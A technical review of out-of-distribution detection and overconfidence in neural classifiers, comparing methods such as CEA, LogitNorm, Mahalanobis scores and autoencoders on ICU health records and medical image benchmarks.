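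Most uncertainty scores got worse as the scaled feature grew, but those of four methods did not. Two of these methods, probabilistic principal component analysis (PPCA) and an autoencoder, do not use the mortality labels. PPCA describes records by a few main directions of variation and gives a low probability to any record that fits them badly. An autoencoder is a network that compresses a record and then reconstructs it, and the reconstruction error is the novelty score.

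The third was the anchored ensemble, whose members differ more than those of an ordinary ensemble. The fourth, Bayes-by-Backprop, learns a distribution for every weight. Its AUC for predicting death on MIMIC-III was 62.8%, compared with 84.7% for an ordinary network, so it is hardly practical. Ulmer and colleagues suspect that its predictions varied mainly because it had fitted the data poorly.

They then left whole groups of patients out of the training data and tested whether the models would recognise them as unfamiliar. The groups included newborns, women, elective admissions, emergency admissions and patients with epilepsy. Only the newborns stood out, and even PPCA and the autoencoder failed on the other groups. The number of unusual features does not explain this, because about 70% of the features differed significantly from the training patients for newborns and 64% did for elective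 admissions in the same database.

In a third test, one database supplied the training data and the other the unfamiliar patients. PPCA and the autoencoder again did best.

Whether a missed detection matters depends on how well the model predicts for the patients concerned. On newborns, the models' AUC for mortality was between 34% and 52%, so rejecting these patients would have been right. On emergency admissions, it was 71% to 74% for most models, and the uncertainty scores identified these patients only slightly better than chance. Emergency admissions made up 87% of the data, which left only about 2,000 stays for training in that test and may explain part of the drop. On patients from the other database, most of the networks reached a mortality AUC of 87%, slightly higher than on patients from their own database. A detector that rejected all the patients from the other database would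 have had a high detection AUC but withheld good predictions.

### Detectors that read the record directly

In *Unmasking the Chameleons*, Azizmalayeri and colleagues repeated the scaling test with far more detectors. They excluded patients with missing values and used records from 54,826 patients in eICU and 18,180 in MIMIC-IV, a newer release from the Boston hospital. Seven detectors modelled the records directly, without a classifier. Another 17 were post-hoc scores, which they applied to a plain fully connected network (MLP), a ResNet and a Transformer.

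These are some of the AUCs, averaged over five runs. LOF (local outlier factor) checks whether a record lies in a sparser region than its nearest neighbours.

| Detector | Network | Trained on eICU, tested against MIMIC-IV | Trained on MIMIC-IV, tested against eICU | eICU, α = 10 | eICU, α = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | none | 96.5 | 99.8 | 80.5 | 90.0 |
| LOF | none | 96.5 | 99.2 | 84.4 | 90.5 |
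| MSP | MLP | 51.2 | 13.4 | 40.5 | 14.2 |
| ReAct | MLP | 52.5 | 74.3 | 45.0 | 31.3 |
| Mahalanobis | MLP | 84.3 | 98.9 | 68.5 | 89.2 |
| MSP | ResNet | 63.6 | 19.5 | 49.4 | 16.8 |
| ReAct | ResNet | 71.8 | 81.4 | 59.4 | 74.8 |
| Mahalanobis | ResNet | 96.9 | 99.7 | 74.4 | 91.3 |
| MSP | Transformer | 74.3 | 66.1 | 50.9 | 71.3 |
| ReAct | Transformer | 73.9 | 64.0 | 50.9 | 69.9 |
| Mahalanobis | Transformer | 84.1 | 94.2 | 59.9 | 87.5 |

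The second column of AUCs shows that overconfidence also occurs without artificial errors. An MLP trained on MIMIC-IV was more confident about eICU patients than about MIMIC-IV patients in roughly 87 of 100 random pairs.

Because ReAct's score stops changing once the activations reach the limit, its AUC levelled off as expected, above 50% on the ResNet and below 50% on the MLP. The AUC also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 19.6 points for the MLP trained on MIMIC-IV and tested against eICU patients.

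LOF and the autoencoder did well in all four columns, and at α = 10 LOF was the best detector in the benchmark. The classifier's accuracy did not indicate how well detection would work. The Transformer predicted mortality best, with an AUC of 89.1% on eICU against 87.9% for the ResNet, but the Mahalanobis score worked better on the ResNet.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues also split each database by a patient characteristic. When they trained on eICU patients older than 70 and treated the younger ones as OOD, every detector had an AUC between 44% and 52%. When they trained on white patients, the highest AUC was 61.1%. MIMIC-IV patients whose first ward was the cardiac intensive care unit were easier to separate from the rest, with AUCs of up to 79.7%.

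They conclude that detection is almost solved for data from a different source but remains unsolved for data close to the training set. For the age split, though, an AUC of 50% may be the right result. A 68-year-old patient has much the same physiology as a 72-year-old, so the low scores could mean that the measurements barely distinguish the two groups.

### CEA on scaled records

For the CEA experiments, Azizmalayeri and colleagues used the same patients from eICU and MIMIC-IV and added three smaller tables. One contains measurements from 1,151 retinal images, which a classifier sorts by whether they show the eye disease diabetic retinopathy. The other two, which are not medical, describe seven varieties of dry bean and the chemistry of red and white wines.

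They tested 16 post-hoc scores with and without CEA. To create the OOD records, they multiplied one feature by α. They repeated this for 50 features (or for every feature if the table had fewer) and averaged the results over three training runs. They set α to 10, 100 and 1,000 for the medical tables and to 2, 3 and 4 for the beans and wines, on which the networks became overconfident at smaller values.

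With an MLP, CEA improved most scores on all five tables. The exceptions were the Mahalanobis score and SHE, which compares an input's features with a stored pattern for each class. The ResNet results, before and after adding CEA, were similar:

| Score | eICU, α = 10 | eICU, α = 1,000 | Retinal data, α = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 47.9 → 69.5 | 13.2 → 93.6 | 10.5 → 90.3 |
| Energy | 46.4 → 69.2 | 13.2 → 93.6 | 18.5 → 90.2 |
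| ReAct | 61.6 → 70.3 | 76.1 → 93.6 | 42.8 → 90.4 |
| KNN | 72.0 → 74.7 | 89.5 → 93.3 | 87.0 → 91.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 77.8 → 77.6 | 93.6 → 93.6 | 91.8 → 91.8 |
| Gram | 35.4 → 55.0 | 6.8 → 24.0 | 6.7 → 38.8 |

At α = 1,000 on eICU, CEA brought 15 of the 16 scores to between 93.3% and 93.9%, from starting values between 7.2% and 93.8%. Only the Gram score stayed low, probably because of an error in its computation. The added term, g(x), seems to account for nearly all of the performance here, so g(x) alone would have been a natural baseline, but the results tables do not include it.

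For smaller errors, MSP with CEA still performed worse than the uncorrected Mahalanobis score, reaching 69.5% against 77.8% at α = 10 and 87.3% against 91.7% at α = 100. Anyone worried only about mis-scaled values would do better to switch to the Mahalanobis score than to repair MSP. Azizmalayeri and colleagues reasonably argue for CEA as a safeguard, because distance scores can fail on other data, as the Mahalanobis score did on ordinary images with their CIFAR-10 ResNet, and CEA lets a user keep a different score and still catch extreme inputs.

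### Are the average gains points or ratios?

Azizmalayeri and colleagues report the effect on MSP as an average improvement of 45.6% on the scaled records of the five tables, and of 41.1% when the OOD patients come from a different database. They do not state whether these are percentage points of AUC or relative increases. With a 45.6% improvement, an AUC of 20% would rise to 65.6% if the figure means percentage points, but to 29.1% if it means a relative increase.

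The reported gains must be percentage points, not relative increases. In the earlier benchmark, MSP on an MLP trained on MIMIC-IV had an AUC of 13.4% against eICU patients. With CEA, every score had an AUC above 50%. Going from 13.4% to 50% is a relative increase of 273%, so even if MSP had gained nothing in the other direction, the two would average 137%. The scaled records lead to the same conclusion, since the gains on the eICU ResNet average 52.9 points across the three factors, or 280% in relative terms.

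If the second figure is in percentage points and the uncorrected AUCs were close to those in the benchmark (51.2% and 13.4%, or 32.3% on average), CEA raised MSP's average AUC to about 73% across the two databases. On the same task, the autoencoder averaged 98% and the Mahalanobis score on an MLP averaged 92%. By this rough estimate, CEA made a badly misleading score useful, but still far worse than the best available.

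### Why MIMIC-IV produced more overconfidence

CEA helped more when the network was trained on MIMIC-IV than on eICU, because the network trained on MIMIC-IV was more overconfident. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attribute this to MIMIC-IV being more homogeneous, since it comes from a single hospital while eICU combines many. They suggest that varied training data makes a network less overconfident.

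A plausible mechanism is that narrower training data turns the same reading into a larger standardized input, which can produce larger activations. Suppose heart rate has a standard deviation of 15 beats per minute in the single-hospital data and 20 in the mixed data. A reading 60 beats per minute above the mean is then four standard deviations out for a network trained on the single-hospital data and three for a network trained on the mixed data.

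But two databases cannot establish the cause, because they differ in many other ways. MIMIC-IV has a third as many patients as eICU and a higher death rate (12.57% versus 6.77%). *Multi-environment evaluation and decision-level analysis of clinical prediction models under dataset shift* (2026) also mentions that MIMIC and eICU differ in the distributions of variables and in how hospitals acquire the data. If eICU simply contains more recording errors, for example, a network trained on MIMIC-IV and tested on eICU would be given extreme values that are absent from the reverse test, regardless of how varied the training patients were.

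The older results in *Trust Issues* do not fit the homogeneity explanation well either. If it were right, models trained on the single-hospital MIMIC-III should have done worse than those trained on eICU. Instead, Bayes-by-Backprop and the anchored ensemble did noticeably better when trained on MIMIC-III, and the bootstrapped ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout did slightly better.

The eICU database could provide a cleaner test. An experimenter could train some networks on patients from one or two of its hospitals and others on patients from all of them, keeping the number of patients and the share of deaths the same, and then compare the networks' confidence on MIMIC-IV.

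### Why CEA adds little to a Transformer

On the eICU Transformer, MSP improved as the error grew, and CEA barely changed it:

| Score and network | α = 10 | α = 100 | α = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, Transformer | 51.7 | 56.1 | 71.7 |
| MSP with CEA, Transformer | 52.5 | 58.3 | 73.5 |
| MSP with CEA, ResNet | 69.5 | 87.3 | 93.6 |
| Mahalanobis, Transformer | 63.3 | 83.6 | 90.7 |

The Transformer avoids the worst failure, but the corrected ResNet detects far more of the errors. On the retinal data, the Transformer did not avoid the failure completely, as MSP had an AUC of 38.4% at α = 10 and rose above 50% only at α = 1,000. In a two-dimensional toy example from the Chameleons benchmark, the Transformer's confidence rose with distance in some directions and fell in others.

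Azizmalayeri and colleagues explain this by noting that the proofs of overconfidence assume a network made of affine pieces. A Transformer does not meet that assumption because of its activation functions and its attention mechanism, which computes how strongly each part of the input should influence the others.

Breaking the piecewise affine assumption is not enough to prevent overconfidence. GELU networks also break it, yet they become certain far from the data, as ReLU networks do. The design of this Transformer is a simpler explanation.

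Gorishniy, Rubachev and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data*, introduced both the ResNet and the Transformer used in these tests. Their Transformer, called FT-Transformer, turns each feature into a vector and adds one further vector, the classification token, which gathers information from the others. The last step computes the prediction from that token:

ResNet: prediction = Linear(ReLU(BatchNorm(x)))

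FT-Transformer: prediction = Linear(ReLU(LayerNorm(x)))

If a value is a thousand times too large, batch normalisation leaves it that way, but layer normalisation limits it. Layer normalisation rescales each vector to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so none of its d values can exceed √(d − 1). With 192 units, the limit is 13.8, before a learned scale and shift that are the same for every input.

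Errors in the record cannot push the penultimate activations past this limit, so the logits are also bounded and the probability of a class cannot tend to 1. The limit also leaves CEA little to measure. Layer normalisation would therefore explain why MSP does not collapse on the Transformer and why adding CEA hardly helps.

Attention may still contribute. The first layer has no normalisation before its attention step, so the classification token's attention weight on a feature depends exponentially on that feature's value. As the value grows, the weight can go to 1 or to 0. If the weight goes to 0, the classification token gets nothing directly from the wrong value in that layer, although the value may still reach it through the other features.

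Replacing only the last batch normalisation in the ResNet with layer normalisation would help to separate the two explanations. If MSP then stopped collapsing, attention could not be essential. The CEA experiments do not include this comparison.

### Training with logits of fixed length

LogitNorm is meant to reduce overconfidence during training. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022) traces the problem to the standard cross-entropy loss. Once a network classifies a training example correctly, training can reduce the loss further just by making the logits larger. Doubling the logits (3, 1) to (6, 2) leaves the prediction unchanged but raises the confidence from 88% to 98%. When Wei and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, its logit vectors kept getting longer for both familiar and unfamiliar images.

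LogitNorm removes this incentive. Before computing the loss, it replaces the logits z with

z / (τ‖z‖)

where ‖z‖ is the length of the logit vector and τ is a constant (unrelated to CEA's cutoff). Every vector now has length 1/τ, which is 25 for the value of 0.04 that Wei and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. The logits (3, 1) and (6, 2) give the same loss, so the network can improve only by changing the direction of the vector. If τ is too large, the loss cannot get close to zero. With ten classes and τ = 1, it never falls below 0.80, which makes training difficult.

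On CIFAR-10, LogitNorm cut the average FPR95 of MSP over six OOD sets from 49.5% to 15.7%. On CIFAR-100, it cut the average from 79.8% to 58.5%.

The fixed length applies only during training. To score a new input, Wei and colleagues use the original logits, whose length has no limit. A ReLU network trained with LogitNorm is still made of affine pieces, so the theorem about scaled inputs continues to apply to it. Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained MLPs in this way and tested them with and without CEA:

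| Data | Score | α = 10 | α = 100 | α = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | MSP | 55.0 → 67.3 | 61.7 → 82.7 | 64.6 → 89.9 |
| eICU | ReAct | 53.5 → 65.8 | 55.1 → 80.4 | 54.2 → 89.2 |
| Retinal | MSP | 35.2 → 65.0 | 32.6 → 85.7 | 31.7 → 90.0 |
| Retinal | ReAct | 20.3 → 61.0 | 11.9 → 84.2 | 9.1 → 89.1 |

On eICU, LogitNorm recovered much of the lost detection performance even without CEA. MSP rose to 64.6% as the error grew, whereas with an ordinary MLP in the earlier benchmark it had fallen to 14.2%. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives no distance by which the network must become certain. If training with LogitNorm keeps the logits small, a factor of 1,000 may not be enough to make the network certain.

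On the retinal data, MSP stayed well below 50%, and clipping with ReAct made it worse. CEA raised both scores to about 90%, so LogitNorm and CEA can be used together. LogitNorm alone was not reliable on these tables.

### What scaling one feature leaves out

Multiplying a feature by 1,000 creates exactly the failure that CEA corrects. The experiment confirms that the correction works at realistic distances, which the proofs do not guarantee because they concern unlimited scaling. It cannot show how often real hospital data contains such inputs, and no other CEA experiment estimates this.

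The artificial errors are also stranger than real ones. The eICU table has only 19 clinical variables, so the 50 scaled quantities must be individual statistics, such as the mean heart rate in one window. Multiplying that mean by 10 could produce an average of 800 beats per minute in a window whose maximum is 110, which is arithmetically impossible. A misplaced decimal point in one glucose reading would instead change at least eight features, because the reading falls in both the full window and one of its halves, and it would change the maximum, mean, standard deviation and skewness of each.

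The obvious alternative is to check each feature against its normal range. None of the 16 baselines does this, because all of them start from a trained classifier's outputs or features. Many of the errors would be obvious in the original units. For example, multiplying a blood pH of 7.4 by 10 gives 74, which is impossible for blood.

The check works less well if the experimenter multiplies standardised values, because a value near the mean stays near the mean. Suppose each feature follows a standard Gaussian and the training data range from −4 to 4. Multiplying a value by 10 takes it outside this range only if it was more than 0.4 from zero, which is true of 69% of values. If familiar records never leave the range, the check flags those 69% and gives the other 31% the same score as familiar records, so its AUC is 69% + 31%/2, or about 84%. With a factor of 100, the AUC would be 98%.

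This calculation is idealised. Real measurements have longer tails, and a familiar patient with almost 600 features will sometimes exceed one of the limits. Still, the estimate for α = 10 is well above the 69.5% of MSP with CEA and close to the 84.4% that LOF achieved when applied directly to the records. Of the methods tested on these data, LOF and the autoencoder are the closest to a range check, and their results suggest that extreme single values are easier to find in the record than in the network's activations.

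A range check would be less effective at detecting patients from another hospital, whose individual values may all be ordinary. The autoencoder and PPCA also use combinations of values, which may be why they detected those patients so well. The most useful comparison still to be made is therefore between CEA and a detector that works on the inputs.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues also state in their abstract that CEA "does not damage performance in any scenario". This is wrong as written, because their tables contain small losses. On eICU at α = 10, the AUC of the Mahalanobis score fell from 77.8% to 77.6% on the ResNet and from 72.8% to 72.6% on the network trained with LogitNorm. On the retinal data it fell from 85.9% to 85.8%. In the earlier benchmark, the Mahalanobis AUC on the eICU ResNet at α = 10 varied by 2 points between runs. Losses of 0.1 or 0.2 points are therefore negligible, and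 the claim is accurate enough in practice, at least for the AUCs in these tables.

### Later work on health records and other tables

In *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) reused three of the Chameleons tests on eICU: the age split, the ethnicity split and the scaled features. Their detector is a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, which learns its activation functions as flexible curves. Training changes each curve only near the values in the training data. The detector compares the trained curves with an untrained copy. If the two respond alike to an input, the input probably lies where there was no training data.

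They report the best overall average on each of their seven benchmarks, which covered images as well as patient records. The detector uses features from a classifier, which for the patient data was an FT-Transformer, the architecture least affected by extreme activations. The patient results therefore do not show how well the method would work with features from an overconfident MLP or ResNet.

Many clinical models are not neural networks. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* (2025) uses XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, to predict whether patients will die or return to intensive care within seven days of leaving it. XGBoost has no penultimate layer for CEA to measure. To judge how different a patient was from a hospital's training data, the researchers trained an autoencoder on the same features and used its reconstruction error.

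Some models predict a number or a survival time instead of a class. *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* (2026) points out that such models have no class probabilities or logits, so MSP and energy cannot be computed for them. CEA's extra term could still be computed if the model were a neural network, but it would need a different score to correct.

In *CCD*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026) question how these tests define success. They note that tests on tabular data either split the data at random or treat a new group of patients as OOD. They argue that a detector should reject a record only if its class is new, even if it comes from a new source. By that standard, a detector that flagged every patient from another hospital would be raising false alarms for those in known classes. The 87% AUC for predicting mortality across databases in *Trust Issues*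 supports this view. But that is one prediction task, and the models in the same study did worse on emergency admissions, which also belonged to known classes.

Wu and colleagues studied models such as TabPFN, which receive labelled examples along with each new record and predict without further training. These models showed the reverse of the overconfidence in ReLU networks. On a table of gesture recordings, TabPFN's median confidence was 0.98 for known gestures from familiar sources, 0.51 for known gestures from new sources, and 0.76 for an unknown class. MSP would therefore have tended to reject known gestures from new sources before the unknown class. A nearest-neighbour distance detected the unknown class with an AUC of 86.7%, against 17.7% for confidence, but it also tended to flag new sources.

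The CCD method removes one group at a time from the labelled examples and scores its records as if they came from a new source. This shows how high a novelty score records from an acceptable new source normally get. CCD then combines three distances with the model's confidence, each measured against those normal scores. On 14 tables in which every test record came from a new source, CCD had the highest AUC of 17 detectors, 7.4 points above a nearest-neighbour score that CCD's developers had tuned to respond as little as possible to new sources.

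## Tests on standard and medical images

On a ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-10, adding CEA to MSP raised the AUC from 0.2% to 74.4% for adversarially altered images, but only from 88.4% to 88.7% for images from other datasets. On CIFAR-100, the effect of CEA on images from other datasets ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 0.5 across all 16 scores. Ordinary unfamiliar photographs seldom produce the extreme activations that CEA measures.

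### Scaled, altered and ordinary unfamiliar images

Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained a plain fully connected ReLU network and a ResNet-32 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and tested each network on three kinds of OOD image:

- **Scaled images:** familiar images with one input value multiplied by 10.
- **Altered images:** familiar images changed in 20 steps to increase the network's classification error, with each pixel moving by at most about an eighth of the brightness range.
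- **Other datasets:** the average over four collections, which include house numbers and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes).

These are the AUCs of MSP before and after adding CEA:

| Training data | Network | Scaled | Altered | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Plain | 46.3 → 63.2 | 26.1 → 73.1 | 77.5 → 89.9 |
| MNIST | ResNet-32 | 52.5 → 54.3 | 59.7 → 97.3 | 98.3 → 98.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain | 14.3 → 90.0 | 11.0 → 39.0 | 57.3 → 59.1 |
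| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | 88.0 → 99.3 | 0.2 → 74.4 | 88.4 → 88.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain | 8.0 → 84.7 | 11.1 → 31.7 | 49.7 → 50.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-32 | 29.0 → 97.6 | 2.0 → 91.5 | 75.0 → 75.1 |

The AUC gains give a rough estimate of the share of OOD images that cross CEA's cutoff. This assumes that familiar images never cross it, that OOD images that cross it rank above all familiar images, and that these OOD images would otherwise rank like the rest. If a share s of the OOD images crosses, the AUC rises from A to A + s(1 − A). On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, s is about 94% for scaled images, 74% for altered ones and 3% for other datasets. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet, it is below 1% for other datasets.

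For the plain MNIST network, the same estimate gives 55% for other datasets. The brightness of the images may explain this. A handwritten digit is a thin white stroke on black, while photographs and pictures of clothes have many more bright pixels, so their effect on a plain network is like that of digits with scaled-up pixel values. CEA helped here, but the uncorrected ViM and nearest-neighbour scores, at 98.0% and 97.6%, still did better than MSP with CEA.

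Azizmalayeri and colleagues describe the ResNet's gains on other datasets as marginal. The gains were marginal on both CIFAR datasets, but some scores improved greatly on MNIST, where CEA raised the maximum logit from 76.5% to 99.0% and GradNorm from 62.8% to 98.3%.

Scaled MNIST images remained hard to detect for every method, and no score exceeded 68.0%. Most pixels in a digit image are black, with a value of zero, and multiplying them by 10 changes nothing, so many of the scaled images were probably identical to the originals.

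The AUC for altered images using MSP remained below 50% on the plain CIFAR networks, even with CEA. The attack only has to increase the classification error, and many moderate activations can do that without any extreme ones.

The paper also concludes that varied training data reduces overconfidence, partly because CEA improved detection of other datasets less for networks trained on CIFAR-100 than for those trained on CIFAR-10. The results without CEA do not support this. With the ResNet, MSP separated other datasets from CIFAR-100 less well than from CIFAR-10 (75.0% against 88.4%). The small gain from CEA on CIFAR-100 shows that extreme activations were rare, but a network can be overconfident without them.

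### Do distance scores make CEA unnecessary?

The case for CEA as a safeguard rests partly on the Mahalanobis score's failure on other datasets with the CIFAR-10 ResNet. However, the appendix of the CEA paper includes a variant without this weakness. The relative Mahalanobis score takes an input's distance to the nearest class and subtracts its distance to the training data as a whole. These are AUCs on the ResNet-32:

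| Score | CIFAR-10, scaled | CIFAR-10, altered | CIFAR-10, other | CIFAR-100, scaled | CIFAR-100, altered | CIFAR-100, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Mahalanobis, no CEA | 98.0 | 99.9 | 87.4 | 99.2 | 99.8 | 71.7 |
| Temperature-scaled MSP with CEA | 98.5 | 99.6 | 88.9 | 98.1 | 99.6 | 75.8 |
| Maximum logit with CEA | 97.6 | 83.8 | 90.2 | 97.9 | 98.7 | 81.5 |
| DICE with CEA | 93.1 | 88.6 | 90.1 | 96.7 | 99.4 | 82.5 |

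There is little reason to prefer a corrected score on CIFAR-10, but the case for CEA is stronger on CIFAR-100. There, DICE and the maximum logit were about 10 points better than the relative Mahalanobis score at detecting other datasets, but without CEA they had AUCs below 5% on scaled and altered images. With CEA, they remained strong at detecting other datasets and no longer failed on the scaled and altered images.

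Adding CEA to a distance score sometimes reduced performance, by at most 0.4 points. For example, performance with the Mahalanobis score fell from 98.5% to 98.1% on altered MNIST images with the plain network.

ViM's uncorrected AUCs on the CIFAR-100 ResNet were identical to those of energy for all three kinds of image (5.6%, 0.1% and 82.1%), so it did not behave like a distance score there. A standard ResNet-32 for small images has only 64 penultimate units. If ViM's principal space took up all 64 directions, the residual would always be zero and only the energy term would remain. This may also be why ViM failed completely on altered CIFAR-10 images.

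### The energy score on the plain CIFAR-10 network

One result is out of line with all the others. On the plain CIFAR-10 network, CEA hardly changed the energy score but transformed the maximum logit on scaled images:

| Score | Scaled | Altered | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 3.9 → 4.4 | 5.9 → 6.3 | 50.0 → 50.0 |
| Maximum logit | 20.2 → 94.0 | 8.4 → 35.5 | 67.7 → 72.5 |

The energy score is closely related to the largest logit, since with ten classes the energy always lies within log 10, or about 2.3, of minus the largest logit. CEA also improved other energy-based scores on this kind of network, so the network did produce extreme activations. On scaled images, CEA raised ReAct from 71.6% to 94.4% and ViM from 71.2% to 95.2%.

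The anomaly may occur because the average energy on familiar data is close to zero, which would make the weight λ too small to matter, but this is a conjecture (see "Measuring extreme activations and adding them to the score"). Clipping or adding a residual would move that average away from zero, which would explain why ReAct and ViM improved.

But such an average would be unusual, because the ten logits would have to average about −2.3 or less. A small λ also cannot explain why energy and the maximum logit differed by 16 points on scaled images before any correction. The two results may come from different training runs. On altered images with the CIFAR-10 ResNet, CEA brought the scores in the paper's main results (MSP, energy, ReAct and ViM) to between 58.6% and 74.4%. It brought the logit and probability scores in the appendix to between 83.8% and 99.6%, apart from OpenMax, which was already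 at 99.9%. The code is public, so rerunning the experiment and printing the average energy and λ could settle the question.

### OpenMIBOOD: three kinds of medical image

The CEA experiments include no medical images, only a table of measurements taken from retinal images. Other researchers have tested ReAct, ASH and related methods on medical images, most broadly Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*. They compared 24 post-hoc detectors on three classifiers:

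| Familiar images | Classes | Same classes, new conditions | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells in tumour tissue (MIDOG) | 3 | Other scanners | Other tumour types, some from dogs | Cervical and breast cells with other stains |
| Gallbladder surgery (PhaKIR) | 7 | Smoke | Other instruments and operations | Bowel polyps, eye surgery |
| Brain MRI (OASIS-3) | 2 | Another scanner or type of MRI | Strokes, tumours, CT scans | MRI of the heart and abdomen |

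The classifiers identify dividing cells, surgical instruments and Alzheimer's disease. These are the near-OOD AUCs for some of the detectors:

| Detector | Tissue | Surgery | Brain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 91.8 | 97.1 | 99.5 | 96.1 |
| ViM | 62.7 | 81.1 | 98.4 | 80.7 |
| Mahalanobis, penultimate layer | 63.2 | 76.5 | 96.2 | 78.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 61.6 | 55.4 | 97.7 | 71.6 |
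| SCALE | 55.7 | 39.0 | 84.3 | 59.7 |
| ReAct | 57.4 | 48.4 | 70.2 | 58.7 |
| ASH | 56.0 | 40.2 | 76.5 | 57.6 |
| MSP | 55.9 | 50.2 | 53.5 | 53.2 |
| Energy | 56.9 | 40.2 | 49.4 | 48.8 |

ReAct improved on plain energy by 10 points on average, mostly because of the brain scans, but remained 20 points behind the Mahalanobis score. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the gap, because Gutbrod and colleagues tuned the detectors on held-out samples from the same near-OOD datasets, which a hospital would not normally have.

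The Mahalanobis score over all layers leads largely because of differences in how the images were made. Early layers respond to colours and edges, which vary with the scanner and the stain. The score separated tissue almost perfectly when the tumour type, species, scanner and hospital all differed, but did much worse on a different tumour type from the same hospital and scanner. It also learned its layer weights from validation data that included OOD images.

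Feature distances did not perform best in every test. On the far-OOD images for the surgery classifier, ASH reached 65.1%, compared with 51.5% for the penultimate-layer Mahalanobis score and 25.9% for ReAct.

### Overconfidence in the surgery classifier

In the surgery benchmark, the classifier was overconfident on unfamiliar images even without artificial scaling. Its average confidence was 79.1% when it labelled familiar frames as showing a grasper, but 94.0% when it gave the same label to frames of robotic instruments in operations on pigs. Scores based on probabilities or logits had an average AUC of 33.7% on those frames.

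In a plot of the penultimate-layer features, most of the robotic instruments lay near the graspers. This suggests that the classifier mistook them for a familiar class, which can happen without unusually large activations. But the plot reduces the features to two dimensions and does not show their size.

A classifier can be highly confident on unfamiliar images and still be right. Gutbrod and colleagues count the polyp images among the failures because the classifier was more confident on them than on familiar frames. It labelled them "no instrument", which was nearly always correct because only ten of the 1,000 polyp images contain an instrument.

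The design may also have lowered the AUCs. All 427 familiar test frames come from one operation that was not in the training data. A detector that responds to differences between operations would give these frames high novelty scores too.

### Pathology slides

Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, tested 40 existing detectors on digitised microscope slides. They turned each slide into a vector using two foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of images and text. One model describes the whole slide, and the other describes small patches, whose descriptions a further network combines. They trained a ResNet-18 on these vectors to distinguish the two most common types of lung cancer, using 1,293 slides.

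The OOD slides included cancers of other organs. Some are hard to tell apart from the familiar slides because gland-forming cancers of the lung, breast, colon and pancreas look alike under a microscope. These are some of the AUCs:

| Detector | Brain, slide | Colon, slide | Breast, slide | Brain, patch | Colon, patch | Breast, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 94.9 | 94.9 | 93.6 | 73.8 | 84.1 | 71.3 |
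| ViM | 86.4 | 86.6 | 85.5 | 83.2 | 89.8 | 78.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 78.4 | 79.6 | 79.2 | 58.8 | 72.9 | 59.4 |
| Energy | 76.6 | 77.5 | 77.2 | 64.8 | 63.5 | 57.9 |
| ReAct | 73.2 | 71.5 | 68.7 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 56.2 |
| ZIO | 98.9 | 98.8 | 95.5 | 99.4 | 96.3 | 90.1 |

Kahya and colleagues give full results for six OOD sets, and show ASH only in a chart of averages. With whole-slide vectors, ReAct and SCALE both did worse than the plain energy score on all six sets. With patch vectors, the ranking was less consistent. The Mahalanobis score did much better than ReAct on four sets, about the same on one set of pancreatic cancers, and worse on slides with a different type of stain (54.9% against 63.9%).

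Kahya and colleagues propose a method called ZIO. For each familiar class, it averages the foundation model's vectors for a written description and for one example slide. It then scores a new slide by its similarity to the closest average.

ZIO works directly with the foundation model's vectors, whereas the other detectors used the added ResNet-18. Kahya and colleagues chose that network because many detectors need access to internal layers, but they acknowledge that simpler classifiers are more common in pathology. A ResNet is built for images and here receives a single vector, so the comparison may understate how well the other detectors could perform with a more suitable classifier.

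The Mahalanobis score did worse on unfamiliar lung disease, with 79.7% on rare lung cancers and 74.4% on benign conditions that resemble cancer. ZIO fell to 87.0% on the rare cancers but reached 97.3% on the benign conditions.

### Why feature distances often do better on medical images

Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images produce more compact features because they vary less and fall into fewer classes, though the researchers did not test this explanation. The standard deviation of pixel brightness was about 0.15 in their tissue and surgery images, compared with 0.23 in ImageNet.

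The number of classes could also matter more directly. The tissue classifier has 2,048 units and three classes, so changes in at least 2,045 independent directions of the feature space leave its logits unchanged. For the ImageNet ResNet-50, that minimum is 1,048. A distance score can use every direction, but the scores from ReAct, ASH and SCALE are still computed from the logits.

The source of the features may matter even more. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, reused the tissue benchmark but took features from a general-purpose vision transformer that they did not train on the medical images. Their results can be set beside those of Gutbrod and colleagues:

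| Score and features | Other scanners | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, ResNet-50 trained on the tissue | 53.4 | 55.9 | 80.9 |
| MSP, general vision transformer | 46.7 | 48.9 | 62.7 |
| Mahalanobis, ResNet-50 trained on the tissue | 58.6 | 63.2 | 90.9 |
| Mahalanobis++, general vision transformer | 92.6 | 83.8 | 100.0 |

The architecture and the exact form of the Mahalanobis score also differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training. A likely explanation is that training a classifier to find dividing cells does nothing to preserve traces of the scanner, while a general-purpose network keeps many details irrelevant to that task.

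Di Salvo and colleagues propose a detector that reconstructs features with an autoencoder and applies a Mahalanobis distance to the reconstruction errors. It averaged 86.0% over five tests, slightly more than Mahalanobis++ at 85.3%. They did not test ReAct or ASH.

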